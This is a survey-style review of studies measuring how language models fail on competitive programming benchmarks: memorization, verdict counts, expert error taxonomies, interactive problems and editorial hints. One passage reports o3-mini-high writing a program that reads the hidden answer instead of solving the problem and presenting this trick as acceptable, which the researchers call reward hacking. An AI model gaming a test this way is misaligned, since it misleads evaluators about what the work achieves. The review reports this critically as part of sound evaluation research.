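Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, define memorization advantage as the difference between a model's performance on data it saw in training and on similar data it did not see. Developers rarely publish their training data in full, so Djiré and colleagues estimate this advantage from how suddenly performance falls when they reword a task. They order five paraphrases from closest to furthest from the original and ask a model for three answers to each version. If m₀ is the average performance on the original and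 m₁ to m₅ are the averages on the paraphrases, then

sensitivity = the largest of m₀ − m₁, m₁ − m₂, …, m₄ − m₅.

If performance falls from 0.9 to 0.3 at one paraphrase and then stays there, the sensitivity is 0.6. If it falls by the same amount in five equal steps, the sensitivity is 0.12. The measure assumes that memorized answers fail abruptly, while performance based on understanding declines gradually.

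Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code models, all now outdated, on 19 benchmarks. Most had sensitivities below 0.4 on code-writing tasks. StarCoder's training data included both APPS and CodeContests. Its sensitivity reached about 0.8 on APPS but did not stand out in the same way on CodeContests, so a low score is weak evidence that a model has not seen a benchmark.

Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can also mean a model lacks the knowledge to handle a paraphrase. Conversely, a model that has seen many copies of a problem may handle small changes without understanding it. The score is also biased upward, because the largest of five noisy differences will usually be above zero even if the wording has no effect.

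Programs that print an answer without computing it can reveal recall even when the problems haven't been reworded. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) gave three inexpensive models 992 Project Euler problems. When a model wrote a fixed number into its program as the answer, the number was correct 44.3% of the time on the first 100 problems but only 0.1% of the time from problem 401 onward. People discuss the early problems widely online, so recall is the most likely explanation for most of the correct answers to them, but a model could also work out some of the easiest answers before it writes the program.

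## Counting judge verdicts

Researchers can use a judge's verdicts to sort failures without reading any code. They can count how many programs gave a wrong answer, ran too long or did not compile, and compare the counts across algorithm types, difficulty levels and programming languages. This takes less effort than any other kind of error analysis, but the counts depend on the judge's tests, limits and rules as well as on the programs.

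### A grid of 315 problems

Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems from CodeContests. They took 15 problems for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty levels: easy (rated 800 to 1400), medium (1401 to 1900) and hard (1901 to 3500).

Each model wrote one Python program per problem under each of two prompts. The first asked for code only. The second asked for a plan and a mathematical proof, then the code. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is asked to reason in writing before it answers.

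| Problems | Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Code only | 46.0% | 62.2% |
| All | Chain of thought | 36.8% | 63.5% |
| Easy | Chain of thought | 61.9% | 91.4% |
| Medium | Chain of thought | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Hard | Chain of thought | 9.5% | 28.6% |

With the second prompt, GPT-4o solved 29 fewer problems and Claude solved four more. Jha and Jha suggest that GPT-4o often writes a flawed proof and then follows it. Giving the model a correct proof would test this explanation, but they did not try that.

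Difficulty clearly matters, but the evidence that algorithm type matters is weak. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's pass rate ranged from 28.9% on greedy problems, which call for a series of locally best choices, to 42.2% on data structures and implementation. Claude's ranged from 60.0% to 68.9%. Each type has only 45 problems, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is six problems for GPT-4o and four for Claude. A chi-squared test on the counts gives p-values of 0.83 and 0.98, so chance could easily produce differences this large. Jha and Jha nevertheless call greedy problems a critical weakness of GPT-4o.

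### One timeout in 314 failures

The models failed 314 times with chain-of-thought prompting, and only one of these failures was a timeout.

| Verdict | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 183 (92.0%) | 80 (69.6%) |
| Compile error | 6 (3.0%) | 31 (27.0%) |
| Runtime error | 10 (5.0%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Time limit exceeded | 0 | 1 (0.9%) |
| All failures | 199 | 115 |

Jha and Jha conclude that the models' main weakness is algorithmic reasoning, not syntax or efficiency, but their tests could hardly have exposed an inefficient program. They ran each program on at most three public tests, which in CodeContests are the small examples from the problem statement, and allowed five seconds per test.

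For example, the pairwise program for Same Differences would pass. The problem's sample arrays have at most six numbers, and at ten million comparisons a second, the program would take five seconds only on an array of about 10,000 numbers.

Slow programs of this kind were accepted, so the table doesn't count them. If one in ten of Claude's 200 accepted programs were too slow for the full tests, its timeouts would rise from 1 to 21 and make up 16% of its failures. Jha and Jha acknowledge that the light tests partly explain the lack of timeouts, but in their conclusion they still treat that lack as evidence about the models.

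The number of wrong answers is uncertain too. A program had to print exactly the expected output, and Jha and Jha mention no exception for the roughly 30% of Codeforces problems that accept several correct answers. Some programs judged wrong may therefore have been correct.

### Timeouts on full tests

Timeouts are much more common when programs are run on a contest's full tests. *Code Generation with Small Language Models* (Souza, Gheyi and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 280 Codeforces problems rated 800 to 2100. Each model wrote three Python programs per problem, which the researchers submitted to Codeforces.

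Gemma 3 12B exceeded the time limit on 39.3% of its submissions. Only about 17% passed, so timeouts made up almost half of its failures. Gemma 2 9B exceeded the time limit on only 10% of its submissions.

Stronger models also time out on hard problems. Souza and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the 38 problems that o3-mini-high had failed, and o1 solved three. For the other 35, they report 30 timeouts, 14 wrong answers, five memory failures and one runtime error. Some problems appear under more than one verdict because o1 had three attempts at each. Timeouts were also the most common failure in *OJBench*, which uses the complete official tests for 232 olympiad and ICPC problems.

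These results don't show how often GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have timed out, because the share of failed tests that are timeouts varies widely between models. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Gemma 3 12B and 27B exceeded the time limit on 60% to 70% of the tests they failed on the easy versions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rarely did. Running the hidden tests in CodeContests on the programs that Jha and Jha accepted would check this directly.

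Even full tests undercount slow programs, because a judge usually stops at the first error. The first tests on Codeforces mostly check basic correctness, and Yang and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview, the best model in ProBench, had 62% of its failures on the first test. These verdicts don't show how fast the programs would run on large inputs. Official tests can also miss a slow program altogether. In *Beyond the Verdict*, a program with full marks needed 40 billion loop steps on a valid input.

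### Compile errors and the output limit

Claude's compile errors rose from 9 with the code-only prompt to 31 with chain-of-thought prompting. Jha and Jha attribute the increase to a "formatting collapse", in which writing a long proof makes the model worse at following the instructions for presenting its code.

A simpler explanation is that Claude reached the length limit before finishing some programs. Jha and Jha limited each response, including both the proof and the program, to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). They report that Claude often wrote more than 1,000 tokens before starting the code, and that some responses were cut off. A Python program that stops in the middle of a line usually has a syntax error, which counts as a compile error.

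Typical program lengths make this plausible. In the study by Souza and colleagues, Phi-4 14B's Python solutions averaged 205 tokens, and the longest had 1,163. A 1,000-token proof leaves room for an average program but not for the longest ones, and a 1,900-token proof doesn't leave enough room even for an average one. The exact numbers would differ for Claude because it tokenizes text differently.

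Two checks could distinguish these explanations. If the limit caused the errors, the broken programs should come from responses of almost exactly 2,048 tokens, and a higher limit should remove most of the errors. Jha and Jha report neither check. If all 22 extra compile errors came from programs that would otherwise have passed, Claude's pass rate with chain-of-thought prompting would have been 70.5% instead of 63.5%. The limit may therefore have hidden a benefit of reasoning first.

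The share of submissions that fail to compile can also differ greatly between studies of the same model. In *LLM-ProS*, Hossain, Tabassum and colleagues (2025) submitted programs for 166 ICPC World Finals problems to Codeforces. GPT-4o solved none of the problems and had 41 compile errors, or 25% of its submissions. In Jha and Jha's chain-of-thought test, only 2% of GPT-4o's submissions failed to compile. The two studies used different problems, prompts and judges, so their verdict counts can't show which of these caused the difference.

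### Python under time limits set for C++

Problem setters often choose a time limit with C++ in mind. Suppose a correct algorithm takes 0.2 seconds in C++ and 30 times as long in Python. Under a two-second limit, the C++ program passes and the Python program times out.

Some judges give slower languages more time. Aizu Online Judge, for example, allows four seconds for Python and one for C++ (*Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, 2023). Developers who train models on contest problems also have to account for slower languages. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company generated Python reference solutions for its training problems and ruled out Python where the solution's running time was abnormal. This left 70% of the problems available for Python and all of them for C++.

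Most evidence suggests that strong models score higher in C++ than in Python. Every model that Quan and colleagues compared in both languages had a higher Codeforces rating in C++. In *OJBench*, o4-mini solved 46.1% of the problems on the first attempt in C++ and 33.3% in Python, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 44.3% in C++ and 38.9% in Python.

However, a model's training can matter more than the language's speed. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved 5.9% of OJBench's problems in C++ but 14.2% in Python. The benchmark's developers attribute the gap to differences in training data.

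Similar pass rates can also hide differences in which problems a model solves. With three attempts per problem, Phi-4 solved 63.6% of Souza and colleagues' problems in Python and 61.1% in C++. It solved 35 problems only in Python and 28 only in C++. The Python attempts at those 28 problems included 12 timeouts, 18 wrong answers and 9 runtime errors, so speed explains only part of the difference. Some of these problems would probably also have been solved in one run but not in another using the same language, but the study did not measure this.

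A more direct test keeps the algorithm fixed and changes the language. Three of the failed Python solutions that an expert reviewed used a sound method but were too slow. When Phi-4 rewrote them in C++ with the same logic, two passed. The third needed an algorithm with lower time complexity.

### Verdicts in five languages

Verdict counts can help distinguish failures caused by slow programs from those caused by poor knowledge of a language. In *EvoCodeBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) submitted programs for 100 recent LeetCode problems to LeetCode's judge. Seven models each wrote one program per problem in Python, C++, Java, Go and Kotlin, a less widely used language. The table gives results for four of the models.

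| Model | Language | Accepted | Wrong answer | Time limit exceeded | Compile error | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Python | 84 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Kotlin | 78 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Python | 82 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kotlin | 83 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Python | 79 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kotlin | 75 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
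| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Python | 42 | 10 | 37 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kotlin | 42 | 10 | 36 | 8 | 4 |

GPT-5.2 solved fewer problems in Kotlin than in Python because 17 of its Kotlin programs did not compile. Of the 83 that did, 78 (94%) passed. The model gave no more wrong answers in Kotlin than in Python and had fewer timeouts, so its lower score reflects weaker knowledge of Kotlin rather than weaker problem-solving.

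Claude Sonnet 4.5 had between 36 and 42 timeouts in every language, including 42 in C++, so a slow language can't explain them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model often chose inefficient algorithms, and the number of tests its programs passed supports this. In Python, they passed an average of 703 tests per problem, only 6% fewer than Claude Opus 4.5's 749, although Sonnet solved about half as many problems. Many of its programs therefore gave correct answers on most tests and failed late, as slow programs usually do. We can't tell from the verdicts why two models from the same developer differed so much. A difference in how the researchers ran them could also contribute.

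Some failures come from the format of the response rather than the algorithm or the programming language. In every language, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave at least 35 responses from which the evaluation software could not extract a program. Its low scores, such as 11 accepted programs in C++, partly reflect how well it followed the required format.

### The same verdict for different mistakes

A verdict shows how a program failed, such as by giving incorrect output on a test, but not what mistake caused the failure. A program with the right algorithm and one wrong starting value gets the same verdict as a program that solves a different problem. Jha and Jha nevertheless treat wrong answers as failures of mathematical reasoning and edge-case handling.

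The review by Souza and colleagues found this whole range in a single model. A competitive programmer examined 21 problems that Phi-4 had failed. Five solutions needed only small fixes, such as correcting a starting value, and three needed more changes but were still close. Four were on the right track but needed substantial rewriting, and five were fundamentally wrong. Another failure came from the researchers' own software, which had dropped exponents from the problem statement. The sample is too small to give reliable percentages, but it shows that a wrong answer doesn't always mean poor reasoning.

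Compile errors are just as varied. In *InteractBench*, a C++ program by Qwen3-32B did not compile because it tried to flush the input stream, an operation that exists only for output. *Idea First, Code Later* also counts refusals, incomplete code and programs in the wrong language as compile or runtime errors.

Timeouts can come from an infinite loop as well as from a slow algorithm. In interactive problems, a program may also wait for a reply that never comes, which Codeforces reports as "idleness limit exceeded". In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), most of o3-mini's submissions to interactive problems received this verdict, while the model had almost no runtime errors. The verdict shows that communication with the judge stopped, but not whether the program failed to send its query, implemented the protocol incorrectly or used a faulty algorithm.

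## Experts reading failed programs

Verdicts don't show what mistake a program contains, so in two 2025 studies, experienced contestants read language models' failed programs and labelled the mistakes.

The most useful distinction is between idea errors and implementation errors. An idea error is a fault in the method, so the program would fail even if its code carried it out perfectly. An implementation error is a fault in the code for a sound method. For the problem Same Differences, the pairwise program has an idea error, and the program with the 32-bit total has an implementation error.

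### Problems labelled by olympiad medalists

*LiveCodeBench Pro*, from June 2025, has 584 problems from Codeforces, ICPC events, informatics olympiads and university contests. Its developers collected each problem during the contest, before anyone had published a solution. This rules out contamination only for models trained before solutions were published.

A team that included olympiad medalists labelled the problems by algorithm type. Codeforces has its own labels, but any user with an accepted solution can edit them, and some users add false ones on purpose. In the benchmark, one expert labelled each problem and at least one other checked the result. The team also grouped the types by what makes the problems hard:

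- Knowledge-heavy problems require a known technique and often long code. One asks for the fewest changes that make one binary string appear inside another, which a contestant can solve with the fast Fourier transform.
- Logic-heavy problems require a careful derivation, such as a formula for counting the ways to divide numbers into groups.
- Observation-heavy problems depend on one insight, after which the program is short. In one game, two players take turns repainting a row of red and blue cells, and the solution relies on noticing that a table of game positions eventually repeats every 34 entries.

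Same Differences would probably belong to the last group, since the rearranged equation is nearly the whole solution.

### o3-mini's failures compared with people's

The experts read 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. They recorded each program's verdict, the cause of the failure and whether the program failed the sample tests.

| Type of failure | o3-mini compared with people |
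|---|---|
| Error in the algorithm's logic | 34 more |
| Error in the implementation's logic | 25 fewer |
| Failed a sample test | 45 more |

All the errors in initializing variables or formatting input and output were in human programs. The developers conclude that o3-mini's main weakness is its ideas and that implementation is a strength. The three gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because even the smallest is about three standard errors.

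However, the first two rows are largely the same finding. Both groups contain 125 failures, so a group with fewer implementation errors must have more errors of other kinds. The comparison shows how the mix of errors differs, but not how often o3-mini's attempts are based on a wrong idea.

Contestants can also run the sample tests and discard programs that fail them before submitting, while o3-mini had no way to run its code. Suppose a group of people and a model each write 100 programs with idea errors and 100 with implementation errors, and the sample tests expose 60 of the idea errors and 20 of the implementation errors. If the people discard the exposed programs, only a third of their failed submissions have idea errors (40 of 120), compared with half of the model's. The model then looks worse at ideas, although it made the same number of each type of error as the people did.

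This filter could explain much of the difference, since o3-mini's 45 extra sample failures outnumber its 34 extra algorithm errors. Comparing only programs that pass the samples would be fairer. Time pressure may add to the difference, because people who type quickly during a contest make slips that a model would not.

The experts analysed only one model because the work is slow. They chose o3-mini partly because its code was the easiest to read, and they say a preliminary look at other models suggested the same pattern. The paper is inconsistent about the exact version, since its appendix refers to o3-mini-high, the setting with more reasoning.

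### Results by algorithm type

Comparing pass rates across algorithm types can be misleading because some types have harder problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of two-pointer problems, which use two positions that move through an array, and 37% of segment tree problems, which use a data structure for answering questions about parts of an array. But the segment tree problems had an average difficulty rating of 2629, compared with 1777 for the two-pointer problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* therefore gives each model a separate contest-style rating for each algorithm type, which accounts for difficulty. By this measure, o4-mini-high was much stronger on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

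It performed above grandmaster level, one of the highest ranks on Codeforces, on segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming. Most of the models that the developers rated by problem type scored below 1500 on game theory, greedy and constructive problems, where a solver has to find an insight or build an example. On problems with many separate cases, only o4-mini-high exceeded 1500.

Reasoning before answering helped more on some topics than on others. DeepSeek-R1's rating on combinatorics was almost 1,400 points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning, but its gain on game theory was among its smallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on game theory with reasoning than without.

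The developers conclude that models do well when they can apply familiar techniques and badly when they need a new observation. The ratings may exaggerate this contrast, because the types on which models have high ratings also have the hardest problems. Problem ratings are based on human results, and the formula for a model's rating assumes that its success falls with difficulty as steeply as a person's does. If it falls more slowly, the model's rating on each type moves towards the average difficulty of that type's problems. For example, a model that solved half the problems at every difficulty would have a rating of about 1600 on miscellaneous "ad hoc" problems and 2600 on segment trees. Comparing the types on problems of equal difficulty would show how much of the contrast remains.

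Some of the groups are small too. The benchmark has only 27 game theory problems and 21 interactive ones.

### Scores from June 2025 and later ratings

In the original results, o4-mini-high solved 83.1% of the easy problems (rated up to 2000) and 53.5% of the medium ones (up to 3000). None of the models tested solved a hard problem. The published percentages for easy and medium problems fit sets of 71 problems each, so they probably don't cover all 584. With 71 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the medium score runs from 42% to 65%.

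Newer models have surpassed these scores. The best rating on the benchmark in June 2025 was 2116, by o4-mini-high. Google DeepMind's results page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, lists a rating of 2887 for that model, which dates from February 2026, and 2439 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists GPT-5.2 at 2393. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that by September 2025 an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved a World Finals problem that no university team solved.

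A contestant rated 2887 would be expected to solve a problem rated 3200 about 14% of the time, and one rated 2116 about 0.2% of the time. Language models can therefore probably solve some hard problems now, though a rating is only indirect evidence of this.

Ratings from different dates are not strictly comparable, because new problems are added over time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, used separate sets of 166 and 167 problems from consecutive quarters of 2025. The tracking site Codesota lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1769 and DeepSeek-R1 at 1161 on *LiveCodeBench Pro*, 223 and 281 points below their original ratings. The 771-point rise from o4-mini-high to Gemini 3.1 Pro is much larger than these differences. Codesota's list, with updates from May 2026, still ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first but doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

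The failure labels are harder to update than the scores. Anyone can score a new model by running it on the problems, but experts would have to read its failed programs to tell whether it makes the same mistakes as o3-mini. A model that can run its own code should fail far fewer sample tests, which would change the mix of errors even if its ideas were no better.

### A taxonomy built from DeepSeek-R1's errors

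Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, derived their error categories from the programs. They started with 117 problems from nine regional contests held in 2024, five from the ICPC and four from its Chinese counterpart, the CCPC. They removed 21 of the hardest problems, five that relied on images, nine with statements that were hard to put into a prompt and two that the judge's website did not accept submissions for. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one C++ program for each of the remaining 80 problems, and the judges accepted five.

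Two leading members of a university programming team read 60 of the 75 failed programs at least twice and described every error in a short phrase. When a program had several errors, they repaired it until the judge accepted it, then put the suspected faults back step by step to see which ones made it fail. This gives stronger evidence than reading alone, because a line that looks wrong may be harmless. A third team member settled disagreements.

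| Class | Share of all errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 28.6% | Printing 1 and 2 repeatedly when the task asks for an order without repeats |
| Boundaries | 15.5% | Mishandling the smallest or largest input |
| Conditions | 8.7% | Writing an if statement that skips a necessary step |
| Mathematical problems | 8.1% | Applying a formula where it doesn't hold |
| Greedy algorithms | 5.0% | Making locally best choices that lead to a worse overall result |

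The design errors include choosing the wrong algorithm (12.4%) and misunderstanding the problem (10.6%). Smaller classes cover data types, syntax, input and output, and four more algorithm types. The published figures contain a mistake, because the six algorithm-specific classes reportedly make up 36.7% of the errors but add up to 29.7%.

The percentages are shares of errors, not of programs. They are consistent with a total of about 160 errors, or roughly two per failed program. If no program had more than one design error, about 61% of the failed programs would have one, twice the percentage in the table.

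The share of idea errors is also unclear. Design errors are idea errors, and faulty conditions are usually implementation errors. But the algorithm-specific classes include both idea errors, such as using a greedy rule that doesn't work, and implementation errors, such as forgetting to mark which points of a graph the program has visited. Idea errors make up 29% to 65% of the total, depending on how one counts these classes. The taxonomy therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about o3-mini.

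### Repairs based on the taxonomy

Wei and colleagues used the labels to guide repairs. After diagnosing a program's errors, they chose from seven kinds of instruction, such as to correct the output format or to replace the whole algorithm, and asked the model to revise its code over several turns. If that failed, the model started again with a prompt that gave the algorithm's main ideas, implementation details and constraints.

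The number of accepted programs rose from 5 to about 30 after the conversations and to 46 after the fresh starts. It rose from 0 to 27 of 36 problems in the medium group, which Wei and colleagues call bronze, but only from 1 to 8 of 31 in the hardest group, silver.

The labels may account for little of the gain. People took part in the diagnosis, the model received feedback from the judge, and the final prompts supplied algorithmic ideas, so some of the gain reflects how well the model can code a method it is given. Wei and colleagues also didn't test how many problems DeepSeek-R1 would have solved with the same number of fresh attempts and no diagnosis.

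### Agreement between annotators

To check the taxonomy, the two annotators independently labelled the 15 failed programs that they had set aside. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

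A kappa of 0.86 is high, but it comes from only 15 programs and an unfinished taxonomy. The annotators set aside errors that fitted no class, and Wei and colleagues added the six algorithm-specific classes at this stage. The kappa is therefore little evidence of how reliably people can apply those classes.

Annotators' raw agreement rate can be high even when they disagree about every case that either of them flags. In *Idea First, Code Later*, an expert and Gemini 3 Pro checked 22 model-written explanations for errors in understanding the problem. On one yes-or-no question they agreed in 20 cases, or 91%, but kappa was −0.05. This is possible only if each flagged one explanation and they chose different ones. *LiveCodeBench Pro* describes how experts cross-checked the algorithm types but reports no agreement score for its failure labels, including those that separate idea errors from implementation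 errors.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because one fault can fit several labels. In the problem *Rolling Stones*, a four-sided stone rolls across a triangular board. DeepSeek-R1's program moved the stone as if the board were rectangular, so it missed some legal moves and allowed some impossible ones. Wei and colleagues use the program as an example of an incomplete search. The error could equally count as a misunderstanding of the problem, which would move it from the algorithm-specific errors to the design errors.

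### Interactive problems

On interactive problems, o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1500, some 600 points below its overall rating. In one such problem, the program must find the position of the k-th zero in a hidden array of zeros and ones. It can query the sum of any stretch of the array, but only a limited number of times. A good program queries the sum of the first half, works out how many zeros that half contains, and continues in whichever half contains the k-th zero. For an array of eight numbers, this takes three queries.

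The medalists found that one of o3-mini-high's programs tried to read the hidden answer instead of solving the problem. The problem, from a 2025 ICPC championship, allows up to 500 queries to discover a hidden expression. On Codeforces, users can challenge a program with their own test, and for interactive problems that test may include the hidden data. The program checked this extra input for the expression and printed it if it was there. Otherwise it printed a fixed guess. The model's response described the full solution as "extremely challenging" and presented the trick as an acceptable alternative.

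The developers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The trick would not work in normal judging, which doesn't provide the extra input. The program also fits neither main label well, because it contains no attempt to implement a real method.

### A benchmark of 322 interactive problems

Twenty-one problems are too few to study this weakness in detail. *InteractBench* collects 322, including 220 from Codeforces and 61 from ICPC events. Each problem comes with an interactor, a program that holds the hidden data, answers queries and enforces the query limit, so researchers can run the tests without a contest site.

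GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro drafted the interactors and the programs that generate test data. The developers then checked each interactor against 15 accepted and 15 rejected human submissions, plus 15 deliberately broken programs, and required the right result on all 45. Experts corrected 31 problems that still failed after three rounds.

The developers tested 16 model configurations, with ten C++ programs per problem. The table gives results for seven of them, all from 2025.

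| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All, pass@1 | All, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 51.2% | 36.7% | 55.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 64.5% | 27.6% | 10.4% | 33.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 25.9% | 9.2% | 30.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.1% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 25.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.8% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 15.9% | 31.2% |
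| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 30.8% | 12.3% | 2.4% | 14.8% | 26.2% |

The scores are consistent with a total of 298 problems, the number left when the 24 IOI problems are removed from the full 322. The two leading models drafted the interactors, which could give them an advantage if they interpret an ambiguous problem statement the same way when solving it. The checks against human submissions make a large advantage unlikely.

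Claude Opus 4.5's low score is surprising because the model almost matched GPT-5.2 on LeetCode problems in EvoCodeBench. About 17% of its programs did not compile. Even if all of those had compiled and passed, its score would have been only about 33%, so compile errors explain less than half of the gap.

### What makes interaction hard

To isolate the effect of interaction, the developers gave five model configurations the hidden data at the start on 150 of the problems. GPT-5.2's pass@1 rose from 51.1% to 76.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's with reasoning rose from 31.3% to 56.0%. However, revealing the data also removes much of the algorithmic work. A program that has the whole array can find the k-th zero with a simple loop and needs no strategy for choosing queries. The gains therefore don't show how much of the difficulty comes from communicating with the judge.

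A second experiment suggests that the mechanics of communication have little effect on C++ scores. A ready-made template for sending queries and reading replies changed the C++ scores of the same five configurations by at most 1.5 percentage points. In Python, the template considerably helped one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, whose score rose from 6.0% to 13.1%.

*InteractBench* also uses software to give each failed run one label. For GPT-5.2, 61.2% of failures were wrong answers, 15.8% broke the communication rules and 10.1% used too many queries. Unusually, 40.1% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs stalled while waiting for input. Its programs may have been written for ordinary problems and never sent a query.

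A run with several faults is counted only under the first that applies in this order: breaking the rules, exceeding the query limit, giving a wrong answer. A program whose method could never solve the problem therefore counts only as a rule violation if it also sends a badly formatted query.

The developers treat wrong answers as errors in the algorithm and the other two labels as failures of interaction, but this doesn't match the distinction between ideas and implementation. A program that searches for the k-th zero by asking about one position at a time may exceed the query limit because its method is poor, which is an idea error. One rule violation by DeepSeek-V3.2 was a small implementation error, in which the program sent −1 as a position because it had never set the variable to a valid value. Another program by the same model used the same strategy with a valid default and passed.

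## Separating the algorithm from the code

Expert labels such as those in LiveCodeBench Pro depend on a reader's judgement of what went wrong. Researchers can test for the cause more directly by giving a model the right algorithm for a problem it has failed and checking whether its next program passes. If it does, the missing step was finding the algorithm. If not, the fault is probably in the implementation.

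For the problem Same Differences, a hint to count equal values of aᵢ − i would help a model that had compared every pair, but not one that already used this method and stored the total in a 32-bit integer, which can overflow.

### Three conditions on 83 problems

*Idea First, Code Later* (January 2026) used editorials to run this experiment. Its 83 problems came from four regional ICPC contests and three exams in a competitive programming course at the National University of Singapore, held between 2017 and 2025. Each problem had the full official tests and an editorial by its setter or tester.

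Nineteen models, all now superseded, wrote one C++ program per problem in each of three conditions:

- **No editorial:** The model received only the problem statement.
- **Own editorial:** The model first explained an algorithm in words, then wrote a program from the statement and its explanation.
- **Expert's editorial:** The model wrote a program from the statement and the contest's editorial.

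In both conditions with an editorial, the prompt told the model to follow it exactly.

### From outcomes to a diagnosis

Suppose a model fails ten problems without an editorial, and the other two conditions give these results:

| Own editorial | Expert's editorial | Problems | Likely diagnosis | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 4 | The model had not found the algorithm | The editorial also fixed an implementation error |
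| Fails | Fails | 4 | The model cannot implement the algorithm | The model could not follow the editorial |
| Passes | Passes | 1 | The model needed to plan before coding | The first attempt was unlucky |
| Passes | Fails | 1 | The expert's method is harder for this model | The last attempt was unlucky |

Chance could account for some of these results. If the model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, trying again without an editorial would solve about two of the ten. With the expert's editorial, the model solved five, so only about three would be due to the editorial. *Idea First, Code Later* did not repeat the no-editorial condition, which would have measured how many problems the model solves just by trying again.

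An editorial can also reveal more than the algorithm. If the editorial for Same Differences mentions that the total needs a 64-bit integer, the model can use it to fix the overflow too, and the table will wrongly list the failure as a missing algorithm. The same could happen with *Dependency Flood*, a problem in the dataset in which a university adds prerequisites between courses one at a time and must reject any that would make the courses take more than K semesters. The expert's editorial explains how to test a new prerequisite and also gives pseudocode for updating the stored results efficiently. A model that knew the method but wrote a slow update could pass because of the pseudocode.

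One way to separate finding the algorithm from coding it is to vary how much of the solution a model is told. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* took problems that GPT-4o had solved at least once in 1,000 attempts and had a model turn the correct programs into descriptions of different lengths. Even about ten tokens of description helped considerably, which suggests that the model often lacked the main idea. Accuracy kept rising with longer descriptions, but these may explain the idea more clearly as well as add implementation details.

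Other editorials reveal too little. The expert's editorial for *Jaunt Through the Garden* leaves a linear-time solution as an exercise for the reader. A model that fails after reading such an editorial may still have had to work out part of the algorithm itself.

### Results for 19 models

The last column shows the percentage by which the expert's editorial reduced failures. GPT-5, for example, failed 27 problems without an editorial and 14 with the expert's, a reduction of 48%.

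| Model | No editorial | Own editorial | Expert's editorial | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% | 48% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% | 38% |
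| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% | 6% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% | 19% |

Finding the algorithm was a major obstacle for the stronger models, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about half as many problems when given the expert's editorial explaining the solution. GPT-4o still failed 72 of the 83 problems with the editorial.

Writing their own editorials did not help the models on average. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1, which solved 14 more problems, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B solved eight fewer. The researchers suggest that a flawed editorial can commit a model to a bad plan, but the loss could also be partly luck, because each model wrote only one program per problem.

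The expert's editorials helped less on hard problems. Average accuracy rose from 8.0% to 16.5% on the third of each contest's problems that the fewest human teams had solved, and from 41.3% to 59.9% on the easiest third. GPT-5 solved 18 of the 29 hardest problems with the editorials, up from 11 without them. Of the 14 problems it still failed, 11 were in this hardest group.

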